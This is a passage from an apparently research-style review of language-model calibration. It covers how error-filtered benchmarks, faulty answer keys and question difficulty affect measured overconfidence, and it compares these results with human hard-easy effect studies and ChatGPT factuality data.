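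Another objection is that the test prompt gives a model no information about how the organisers filtered the questions, since it specifies only the format of the response. Judging the model's calibration on these questions is like checking a weather forecaster's predictions only on the days when they were wrong.

The organisers' position is stronger if the difficulty is visible in the questions. One of their published examples asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A person who knew little about bird anatomy would recognise the question as obscure without being told that the questions were filtered. A model that states 90% confidence on such a question is failing to use evidence of difficulty that the question provides.

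Whether models can recognise such warnings seems to depend on the kind of question. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave fifteen models several types of question, including some whose answers nobody could know. On these, the models recognised that they were guessing and typically stated 25% confidence, which was too low because they guessed right more often than that. So models sometimes lower their confidence without being told how the questions were chosen. But the questions on Humanity's Last Exam have answers, and a model can usually produce plausible reasoning towards one.

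Plausible reasoning seems to cause much of the overconfidence. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model estimate its chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Although these problems were visibly difficult, the model's estimates averaged 62%, and it solved only nine (10%). It often mistook a plausible reduction to a simpler problem for a complete proof. Its estimates still partly distinguished harder problems from easier ones. It solved 5% of the problems to which it gave between 50% and 59%, and three of the eight to which it gave between 80% and 89%. But its confidence was far too high across the whole range.

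People may be better than models at judging a question's difficulty from its content. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and to rate their confidence and the difficulty of each task. The models' ratings had little relation to their accuracy, but the models were more accurate on tasks that human experts rated as easier.

Longer reasoning does not necessarily improve calibration. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models on five other question sets, including SimpleQA. The models often stated more than 85% confidence when they were wrong, and they became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer, especially on questions they answered wrongly. Mei and colleagues then asked a model to look for flaws in the reasoning and state a new confidence. In one example, confidence in a wrong date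 fell from 75% to 20%. This review improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse.

These results mostly support the organisers' view that models should state lower confidence on questions like these. Models are often too confident on visibly difficult questions, which is a defect whether or not the questions were selected because models got them wrong. The results don't show that a model should reach zero calibration error on the exam, because that would also require it to adjust for effects of the selection that it can't detect from the questions.

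Telling models about the filter would help to separate the two. One group of runs would use the ordinary prompt, and another would add that the questions were kept because several strong models failed on them. Both prompts would also need to be tested on unfiltered questions of similar apparent difficulty, to measure how much the warning alone lowers a model's confidence.

A model's calibration error could fall after the warning even if the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model with 3% accuracy could bring its error close to zero by stating 3% confidence on every question. Researchers would also need to check whether the model still gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. If the warning lowered confidence equally on both, the model would have adjusted to the exam's difficulty without getting better at identifying which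 of its answers are right.

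## Audits of the answer keys

The calibration figures from all three benchmarks depend on correct answer keys. An error filter makes wrong keys more common, because it also keeps questions where the model is right and the key is wrong.

Suppose 30 questions in a pool of 1,000 (3%) have wrong answer keys. A model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly and gets 97 wrong. Its answers to the 30 faulty questions will almost never match the key, whether or not they are true. The filter therefore keeps 127 questions, and 30 of them (24%) have wrong keys.

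Better models raise the share of wrong keys among the kept questions, because they make fewer genuine errors. If the model answered only half of the sound questions correctly, wrong keys would make up 6% of the kept questions. If it answered 99% correctly, they would make up 76%. Requiring several models to fail also raises the share, because one right answer is enough to discard a sound question, whereas every model that knows the subject fails a question with a wrong key. This may be one reason annotators agreed less often about the items that survived Phang and colleagues' filter.

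### Right answers scored as confident errors

Suppose the model states 90% confidence on all 1,000 questions and answers 900 correctly, including 27 of the 30 with faulty keys. It is perfectly calibrated, but the faulty keys mark those 27 answers wrong and lower its measured accuracy to 87.3%. On the whole pool, they therefore add only 2.7 points of apparent overconfidence.

The filter keeps the questions for all 27 of these answers, and they make up 21% of the 127 that remain. If the model repeats its answers on the finished benchmark, its measured accuracy is 0 and its measured overconfidence is 90 points. With correct keys, these would be 21% and 69 points. The wrong keys therefore add 21 points to measured overconfidence on the benchmark, compared with 2.7 points on the pool.

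Rerunning the model corrects for wrong answers it gave by chance, but not for mistakes in the answer key, because a model that has learned the correct answer will give it again and be marked wrong again. The model also can't lower its confidence specifically on the questions with wrong keys, since it has no access to the key.

### Checking by someone who hasn't seen the key

The best protection is to have a second person answer each kept question without seeing the key, and to drop the question if the two answers differ. Suppose this person agrees with 95% of the sound keys and gives the same wrong answer as the key for 10% of the faulty ones. Of the 127 kept questions, about 92 with sound keys and 3 with faulty keys remain, so the share of wrong keys falls from 24% to about 3%. Two people who find an answer separately seldom make the same mistake, whereas a reviewer who reads the key first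 may accept a plausible error.

Wei and colleagues used this kind of check for SimpleQA. A second trainer answered every question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and they removed questions where the two answers differed. They also required the two trainers' sources to come from at least two different websites. The trainers' errors were still not fully independent, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and two people who read the same mistaken article will agree on the wrong answer.

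To estimate how many faults remained, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, and the researchers examined each by hand. The grader was wrong in 15 cases. In another 13, the third trainer had given an incomplete answer or contradicted the source they cited. The other 28 were due to real faults in the data, so Wei and colleagues put the error rate at about 3%. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because this method misses any error that all three trainers made.

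Few of the typical faults were simple mistakes in the key. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed or more than one answer was right. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a model that confidently gives the year missing from the key is right but counts as overconfident.

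TruthfulQA wrote its own reference answers and had two outside researchers test them in a smaller check. One researcher judged which of two reference answers was true for 100 questions and disagreed with the answer key on 7%. The other answered 250 questions, and TruthfulQA's grading procedure marked 6% of those answers false. Some of these disagreements came from confusion over whether a question was about the real world or a myth, so the share of plainly wrong reference answers is probably lower.

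### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas and colleagues found more faults than one would expect from the 3% estimate. They compared the keys of 1,218 SimpleQA questions with the cited web pages and the answers of models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer according to the sources, and corrected other keys where they could. They also removed 44 numerical questions because the sources' figures differed from the key by more than 5%. The removed questions made up 12% of the 1,218.

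This doesn't mean that 12% of the original SimpleQA is faulty, because Haas and colleagues favoured hard questions when they chose the 1,218, and hard questions tend to be faulty more often for the reason given above. They also removed questions because sources conflicted in ways the third trainer might not have noticed.

The grading of numbers was also too strict. The key for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,578, and a model that answered 2,111,532 got no credit. Haas and colleagues gave such keys an acceptable range, usually within 1% or 5% of the original figure, but still required an exact match for small counts.

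Removing and correcting questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 56.5%, and the acceptable ranges raised it to 58.4%. The audit did not measure calibration, but if the model's confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence would have fallen by about 4.4 percentage points. Almost half of that drop would come from more tolerant grading.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had a harder job than SimpleQA's trainers. Contributors submitted an explanation with each answer, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify an explanation if that took more than five minutes. Many errors in graduate-level work take longer than that to find.

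In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published a review of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the review covered 321 text-only questions and used both FutureHouse's own literature-search agent and independent experts. Peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the high error rate to the exam's rule for selecting questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

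Phan and colleagues give a lower estimate, based on two audits of 300 questions, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public exam's answers. On biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, rising to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to dispute an answer. Much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how each team decided that an answer was wrong. Phan and colleagues argue that questions this specialised need several reviewers, because one expert may not know a fact that another considers decisive. They add that some questions draw on contributors' research experience, which a literature search may not confirm.

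These are reasonable objections to the 30% figure, but even the organisers' estimate is about five times SimpleQA's error rate. A strict filter can produce a rate that high even if contributors were no more careless than usual. If 3% of the 70,000 logged attempts had wrong keys and the models failed nearly all of those, about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter, or 16%, would have had wrong keys. This figure is rough, partly because reviewers later removed some of the faulty questions.

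### Scores on the corrected exam

Zhai and colleagues published the most useful evidence on calibration, because they corrected the exam and then scored models on both versions. First, outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, while several models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers used both kinds of evidence to approve 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams then independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, models suggested more, and another group of experts made the final choice. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in the set, labeled as uncertain.

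Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong keys. Others corrected wrong answers. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The official answer for the site of the damage was the reticular formation, but the correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

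The next table shows results for text-only questions. Accuracy is the average of five runs, and calibration error is root-mean-square. The "repaired" columns cover only questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | RMS error, all questions | Accuracy, repaired | RMS error, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
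| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55 → 46 | 14.2% → 48.2% | 70 → 39 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66 → 57 | 14.2% → 48.5% | 79 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 |

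Across all questions, the corrections raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points and lowered calibration error by 7 to 10 points. The two changes are similar because the models' confidence hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from answers newly counted as right. The models' ranking by accuracy stayed the same, and their ranking by calibration error barely changed.

The gains also show roughly how many questions had scoring faults. For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the repaired ones, so the repaired questions must make up about a quarter of the text-only exam. That share is well above the organisers' 15.4%, but it includes questions with unclear wording as well as those with wrong reference answers.

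Surprisingly, Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of the repaired questions right but, by the same arithmetic, only about 24% of those that Zhai and colleagues left alone. Many faulty questions may have passed the error filter because their keys were wrong, not because they were hard, so they should be easier than the rest once corrected. Another possible explanation is that models helped to find the faults and suggest the repairs, which could have pulled the new keys toward the answers that models tend to give. Consistent failure by strong models could trigger another expert check, whereas a wrong key that matched the models' answers was less likely to attract attention. Experts had the final say, but the measured improvement could still be somewhat too large. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, though Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than its competitors.

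Models seem to detect some faulty questions and to be slightly less confident on them. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with errors in their wording, the models' mean confidence on them rose by 2 to 11 points. The lower confidence on flawed questions helps only when the fault is visible in the question.

### How much of the overconfidence wrong keys can explain

A faulty question can cause at most one right answer to be marked wrong, so the share of faulty questions limits how many points of overconfidence they can add. On SimpleQA the limit is about 3 points by Wei and colleagues' estimate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain on the cleaned questions suggests a similar limit. GPT-4o's expected calibration error on SimpleQA was 45 points in Chhikara's test, so faulty questions explain very little of it. On TruthfulQA the limit is 6 or 7 points.

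Wrong keys matter more on Humanity's Last Exam, but they explain only a minority of the calibration error. In Zhai and colleagues' results, correcting the keys removed between an eighth and a fifth of each model's error and left 32 to 63 points. Wrong keys are an even weaker explanation for the calibration error of the models that Phan and colleagues tested at the launch. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong and GPT-4o had answered all of those questions correctly, its accuracy would rise from 2.7% to about 18%, and it would still be overconfident by roughly 70 points.

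The corrections also barely affect the earlier argument that Gemini 3 Pro was probably overconfident on the whole pool of submitted questions. Using its corrected accuracy of 48% raises the upper limit on its accuracy across the pool from 89% to about 90%, which is still below its probable mean confidence.

For the newest models, faulty keys account for a growing share of the remaining errors. The best model on the organisers' leaderboard misses about 45% of the exam. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, those keys could account for up to a third of the misses and up to 15 points of overconfidence, out of a total calibration error of 39 points. The uncertain questions, whose keys Zhai and colleagues could not verify, add to the problem because they remain in the corrected set.

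## Experiments on question difficulty and confidence, in people and in models

Error filters and faulty answer keys can make a model look overconfident, but models also look overconfident on unfiltered hard questions. Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since the 1970s, and much of their debate about it concerns how researchers choose the questions.

### The hard-easy effect in people

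Most of these experiments use general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more people. People choose an answer and state their confidence in it, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on question sets where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Many later studies found the same pattern, which is called the *hard-easy effect*.

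Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, pointed out that some of the hard-easy effect would appear even in people with sound judgment, so it isn't all due to people lowering their confidence too little when questions get harder. One cause is the confidence scale, which runs from 50% to 100%. Someone who gets half of the questions right can't be underconfident on this scale, and someone who gets all of them right can't be overconfident. Random errors in using the scale therefore push confidence up on the hardest sets and down on the easiest ones.

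Another cause is that accuracy is part of the overconfidence score. Suppose four groups of people all state 75% confidence and would get 75% right in the long run. On a short test, two groups happen to score 80% and two score 70%. The lucky groups look underconfident by 5 points and the unlucky ones overconfident by 5, although every group is perfectly calibrated.

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's reports of their confidence can have a similar effect. In a simple version of their account, a person senses correctly how likely each answer is to be right but reports it imprecisely. Suppose the person's accuracy is 60% on 100 hard questions and 90% on 100 easy ones, and on a fifth of the questions in each group the person reports the other group's figure by mistake. Mean confidence is then 66% on the hard questions, which is 6 points overconfident,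 and 84% on the easy ones, which is 6 points underconfident. Over all 200 questions, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

### Hand-picked and randomly drawn questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that the choice of questions causes much of the overconfidence in these experiments. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on a clue that they have learned how far to trust. For example, when only one of two large West German cities had a team in the top football league, that city was the larger one in 91% of cases. Someone who has learned this will choose the football city with about 91% confidence, which is accurate for such pairs drawn at random. But quiz writers favor the exceptions, where such clues give the wrong answer. One of the paper's examples, which almost everyone gets wrong, is whether New York or Rome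 lies farther north.

They tested the theory on 80 students at the University of Konstanz, who each answered two sets of questions. For the representative set, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The other set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

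On the 50 hand-picked questions, the students' mean confidence was 66.7% and their accuracy 52.9%, an overconfidence of 13.8 points. When they were certain, they were right 72.4% of the time. They got about 72% of the city pairs right, and their overconfidence was close to zero, though only 90.8% of the answers they called certain were correct. In 1994, Peter Juslin also reported almost no bias on representative questions, with accuracies between 70% and 80%.

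After every block of 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. On the hand-picked questions, their estimates were only about one too low, although their confidence in individual answers implied about seven more correct answers than they actually gave. On the city pairs, their estimates were about nine too low. They seem to have expected roughly 25 to 27 correct answers per block in both cases. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that people base such estimates on how they usually do in quizzes. If so, the students allowed for the habits of quiz writers when estimating their totals but not when judging their confidence in each answer.

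### How much of human overconfidence comes from selection

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the city pairs were easier than the quiz questions (72% right compared with 53%), so the hard-easy effect could explain the difference in overconfidence without selection. They also asked people to compare American states by population, voting rate and level of education. People got 68%, 51% and 49% right on these comparisons and were overconfident. Several other groups, including Brenner and colleagues (1996), later found overconfidence on other difficult question sets. Juslin and colleagues replied that overconfidence at an accuracy near 50% proves little, because the scale leaves no room for underconfidence.

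Juslin and colleagues gathered the results of every study they could find that used two-answer general-knowledge questions and the same confidence scale. They counted a question set as representative only if the researchers had defined a population, such as all the countries of the world, and drawn from it at random. They counted all other sets as selected, even when nobody had described how the questions were chosen. Some of those sets may have been close to representative, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

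| | Selected questions | Representative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples of people | 95 | 35 |
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Overconfidence at a matched accuracy of 65% | 10 points (29 samples) | 5 points (12 samples) |

Mean confidence was the same for both kinds of questions, but accuracy differed. This could be because selection lowers accuracy without giving people a reason to doubt themselves, or because people barely notice when questions are harder. The last row helps separate these explanations because it covers sets on which people did equally badly. Overconfidence was still twice as high on the selected questions, so selection seems to account for about half of their overconfidence at this accuracy. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 representative samples and a comparison across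 different studies.

The 5 points of overconfidence that remain on the representative questions give the other side some support, because Juslin and colleagues estimated that errors in using the scale would produce only 2 or 3 of them. In 1999, Joshua Klayman and colleagues corrected for the fact that accuracy is part of the overconfidence score, and they also found that some overconfidence remained with representative questions. However, Juslin and colleagues found no study with representative questions in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident.

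They also tried to measure how much of the hard-easy effect is real. In the representative samples from their own laboratory, overconfidence rose by 0.63 points for every point of accuracy lost. After they corrected for the scale and chance differences in accuracy, it rose by only 0.20 points. They describe this as nearly eliminating the effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.47, so a fairly large effect is still possible.

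Selection in these studies was usually milder than in an adversarial benchmark. A psychologist who likes surprising facts will include many questions that mislead people, but an error filter chooses questions based on respondents' actual mistakes. The filter could therefore have a larger effect than the review found in people.

### Eleven models on easy and hard question sets

Models show a hard-easy effect too. Across the eleven models and six question sets that Michael and colleagues tested, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. These averages are not very informative on their own, because they depend on the mixture of question sets. The next table gives the averages over the eleven models for four of the sets.

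| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (multiple-choice science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT reading questions | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

Accuracy varies by 37 points across the sets, but mean confidence varies by only 10. The models were slightly more confident on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, although they did far worse on the puzzles. Michael and colleagues did not use an error filter on any of these sets, so the pattern doesn't depend on one.

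The logic puzzles also show that difficulty depends on who is answering. Four of the models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got at least 95% of the puzzles right and were underconfident by about 2 points on average. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right and were overconfident by 41 points on average. GPT-4o got 36% right with a mean confidence of 86%, while o3 got 97% right with a mean confidence of 82%. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 would eliminate the measured overconfidence on these puzzles, but mainly because o3 can solve them.

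Easy questions produced the opposite error, underconfidence. On the SAT reading questions, o3 was right 98% of the time but stated 76% confidence. A benchmark with only hard questions can't detect this underconfidence, which might lead users to waste time checking correct answers.

### Varying difficulty with known probabilities

The four sets differ in topic and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore created LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model guesses the age at which the person will die. It also states its confidence that the guess is within a given margin of the truth. The margin is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, so a model can infer the difficulty from the question.

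Michael and colleagues did not need real people's deaths to score the answers. They calculated the probability that each guess is right from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration:

$$p=\sum_{i=g-m}^{g+m} S_i\,q_i$$

Here *g* is the guessed age and *m* is the margin. *S<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that someone of this sex who has reached the stated age lives to age *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that a person who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Because the score is a known probability, lucky or unlucky answers can't create a hard-easy effect, as they can in short tests on people.

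On the questions with a one-year margin, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a 20-year margin, their confidence was 80.5% and their chance of being right was 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the chance of being right rose by 82 percentage points, while confidence rose by 46.

The next table shows six of the eleven models. The slope is how many points overconfidence rises when a question becomes one point harder. A model whose confidence follows difficulty perfectly has a slope of 0, and one that states the same confidence on every question has a slope of about 1.

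| Model | Mean probability of being right | Mean confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54% | 57% | 3 points | 0.05 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 54% | 54% | 3 points | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (reasoning) | 54% | 53% | 4 points | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 55% | 60% | 9 points | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 53% | 64% | 12 points | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53% | 80% | 27 points | 1.00 |

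The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average, and all of these models came close to that, so the differences in calibration come almost entirely from the confidence they stated. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence regardless of the margin. Across all eleven models, the mean expected calibration error was 3.7 percentage points for those marketed as reasoning models and 15.0 points for the chat models.

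Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of such values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's, but in none of GPT-4o's. After removing every answer with even weak evidence, they still found overconfidence and a hard-easy effect, but only 35 to 45 answers remained from each of those three reasoning models. The best remaining evidence for an advantage of reasoning models comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had 692 answers left and still had an ECE of 4 points.

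Good calibration on LifeEval doesn't necessarily carry over to other questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7's confidence followed the margin closely on LifeEval, but the model was overconfident by 39 points on the logic puzzles. A model can read a one-year margin in the question, but it has to detect a flaw in its own reasoning to identify a puzzle as too hard. Factual questions may differ from both, because the model has to estimate whether its memory of a fact is reliable.

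### Confidence before and after answering

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three models from 2024 with published data on people. The models answered physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school and college level from MMLU and at expert level from GPQA. Like people, they tended to be underconfident on easy subjects and overconfident on hard ones, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. When GPT-4o stated its confidence along with each answer, its ECE rose from 3 points on high-school biology, where it got 95% right, to 49 points on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right.

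School level was not always a good guide to difficulty, since the models sometimes did better on college questions than on high-school ones. This is another reason benchmark makers prefer to test questions on models. Confidence also changed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. It rose when Xu and colleagues told the models to answer as an expert and fell when the models were told to answer as a layman, though accuracy hardly changed.

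Xu and colleagues then asked the model for its confidence before it had answered anything. They showed it ten questions, asked it to estimate how many it could answer correctly, and collected its answers separately. They tested GPT-4o this way on 100 questions from Natural Questions, which has no error filter, and 100 from SimpleQA.

| When GPT-4o stated its confidence | Accuracy and confidence, Natural Questions | Accuracy and confidence, SimpleQA |
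|---|---|---|
| With its answer | 74%, 77% | 31%, 87% |
| After answering ten questions | 74%, 78% | 36%, 78% |
| Before answering ten questions | 74%, 75% | 36%, 25% |

When GPT-4o stated its confidence with its answers, it was 10 points more confident on SimpleQA than on Natural Questions, although it got fewer than half as many right. When it judged the questions in advance, its estimate was 75% for Natural Questions and 25% for SimpleQA. The questions therefore contained enough information for the model to predict that SimpleQA was much harder, but this information had little influence on its confidence after it answered.

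This matters for interpreting SimpleQA because answers from GPT-4 models helped decide which questions it contains. If the filter had mainly kept questions that look easy to such models, GPT-4o's advance estimates should have been far above its score, but they were 11 points below it. Much of its overconfidence on SimpleQA therefore looks like a defect in the model. The filter could still have had some effect that the estimates hide, since advance estimates are often too low. On college biology, for example, Claude 3 Sonnet got about 89% right, and the advance method gave an ECE of 17 points, compared with 4 when the model stated its confidence with each answer. A single estimate for ten questions also doesn't show which of them the model will get wrong.

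When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked students how many of the hand-picked questions they had answered correctly, almost all of the students' apparent overconfidence disappeared. GPT-4o was still overconfident by 42 points when asked the same thing after answering. Its estimate was much lower only when it made the estimate before answering.

### People and models on clues written to defeat a model

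*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) has people and models compete directly on 243 trivia questions. Each question consists of at least five sentences that point to the same answer and become gradually easier. Either team can interrupt as soon as it is confident enough to answer. An early correct answer wins the question, but a wrong one loses points and lets the other team hear more clues.

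The questions were collected adversarially. Writers saw GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence and were asked to keep the model wrong until the second-to-last sentence or later. Sung and colleagues also encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses. Human editors checked that the clues were clear and factually correct.

Seventeen teams of experienced players played 93 matches, some against each other and some against GPT-4o, GPT-4 or the much smaller Mistral-7B. The two GPT models interrupted with wrong answers substantially more often than the human teams, especially early in a question. Lack of knowledge does not fully explain this, because the strongest models were more accurate than about three quarters of the people for most of each question. People still had a better balance of right and wrong interruptions.

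In a separate survey, fifteen players gave an answer after every clue and said whether they would have interrupted. When their answer was right, they would usually have interrupted more than half the time, whereas the models stayed below 45% when they were right. People were also typically less likely to interrupt when they were wrong. The ECE of the models' stated confidence was 22 points for GPT-4o, 26 for GPT-4 and 78 for Mistral-7B. There is no corresponding figure for people, who only decided whether to interrupt.

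These results probably exaggerate the difference between people and models, because the question writers searched for clues that misled a model and nobody did the same for the human players. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same company as GPT-3.5 and may share some of its mistakes. A fair comparison would need a second set of questions written to mislead people.

The rule for when a model interrupts also put the models at a disadvantage. Sung and colleagues set each model's confidence threshold using older questions that were not written to defeat models. If a model was less accurate at the same confidence on GRACE, a threshold that worked well on the older questions would lead to many wrong interruptions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o got fewer than half of the GRACE questions right until they had seen about 90% of the clues. On an earlier set of trivia questions, which were also written to defeat models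 but did so less successfully, GPT-4 got 80% right after 60% of the clues.

Some of the models' mistakes are harder to attribute to the question writers. When the answer was *Philosophical Investigations*, a work of philosophy, models guessed "Fermat's Little Theorem" and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. No human player gave such far-fetched answers. As more clues appeared, people became more likely to interrupt when they had the right answer, but models became less likely to. Misleading clues can cause wrong answers, but they don't explain why a model with the right answer doesn't become more confident as it gets more evidence.

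### An earlier result without a clear difficulty effect

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a task's difficulty and how well calibrated models were on it. They tested Anthropic's models on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and plotted each task's expected calibration error against its accuracy, adjusted for guessing.

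This does not quite rule out a hard-easy effect. The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a model that was overconfident on the hardest tasks and underconfident on the easiest could have a high ECE on both and show no overall correlation. But the largest model was generally well calibrated on these tasks, so any such effect was probably much smaller than in the recent studies.

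Kadavath and colleagues also measured confidence differently, using option probabilities instead of stated confidence, and most of their models had not been trained as assistants. The models with that training looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature. The good results also depended on the format, since calibration became significantly worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

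Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, even though more than half of its questions had been selected because GPT-3 answered them incorrectly. GPT-3 had written its own answers, whereas Anthropic's models chose from a list. Chhikara found something similar for GPT-4o, whose calibration error on SimpleQA almost vanished when it was given multiple-choice options. Selecting questions that one model gets wrong apparently doesn't have to spoil calibration when a different model is tested with a different answer format.

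### Insensitivity to difficulty and selection by outcome

LifeEval's one-year questions state a margin so narrow that any guess will probably miss. Because the model is given that margin, stating 34% confidence when the true probability is about 10% is the model's error, regardless of who chose the questions or why.

The way questions are selected can create a gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If a benchmark maker asked about real people and kept only those who died outside the range the model guessed, the model's accuracy would be zero, and it could not have told from the questions that they had been selected this way.

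Many questions in SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam are visibly obscure and also passed a filter for model errors, so selection and insensitivity to difficulty can both affect the same answer. Insensitivity leaves confidence too high for the difficulty the model could have detected, and selection lowers accuracy further in a way it could not have detected. A single benchmark score can't separate the two effects, because it compares confidence with accuracy only on the questions that were kept. The high calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam would look the same whichever contributed more.

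The review of human studies made some progress by comparing selected and representative questions at the same accuracy. A similar comparison for GPT-4o was less informative and showed no visible effect of the filter. The model's calibration error on SimpleQA was about what one would predict from its accuracy on unfiltered questions.

This may be because the comparison works only if confidence responds to ordinary difficulty. On the representative questions in the review, people's confidence fell by about half a point for every point of accuracy lost. A selected set stood out because accuracy was low but confidence had fallen less than usual. In Chhikara's tests, the models' confidence fell by at most about 0.3 points for each point of accuracy lost between unfiltered sets, and in some models it hardly fell at all. If confidence stays high on every hard set, the comparison can't separate sets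 that are hard because of selection from other hard sets.

The comparison should therefore become more useful as models' confidence tracks difficulty more closely. Suppose a model's confidence falls almost as much as its accuracy when unfiltered factual questions get harder, as DeepSeek-R1's did on LifeEval. If the same model were overconfident by 30 points on a filtered set with a reliable answer key, insensitivity to difficulty would explain little of that overconfidence, and selection would be the more likely cause.

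## What is known about accuracy and confidence in ordinary use

Developers can measure how their models do in typical use because they have records of what people ask. OpenAI has published such measurements in its *system cards*, the documents about testing and risks that accompany a new model. The cards contain much more about accuracy than about confidence, and they don't cover other developers' models, such as Claude or Gemini.

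### Error rates in ChatGPT conversations

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could search the web, as ChatGPT does by default. Another language model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each response and checked them for minor and major errors. The first two columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart of the results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column shows how often each model answered wrongly on SimpleQA without web access.

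| Model | Claims with an error, ChatGPT | Responses with a major error, ChatGPT | Wrong answers, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 40% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 52% |

The error rate for claims includes minor errors, while the rate for responses counts only major ones. gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of responses would contain an error. Only 4.8% contained a major one, so most of the wrong claims were either minor or concentrated in a few responses.

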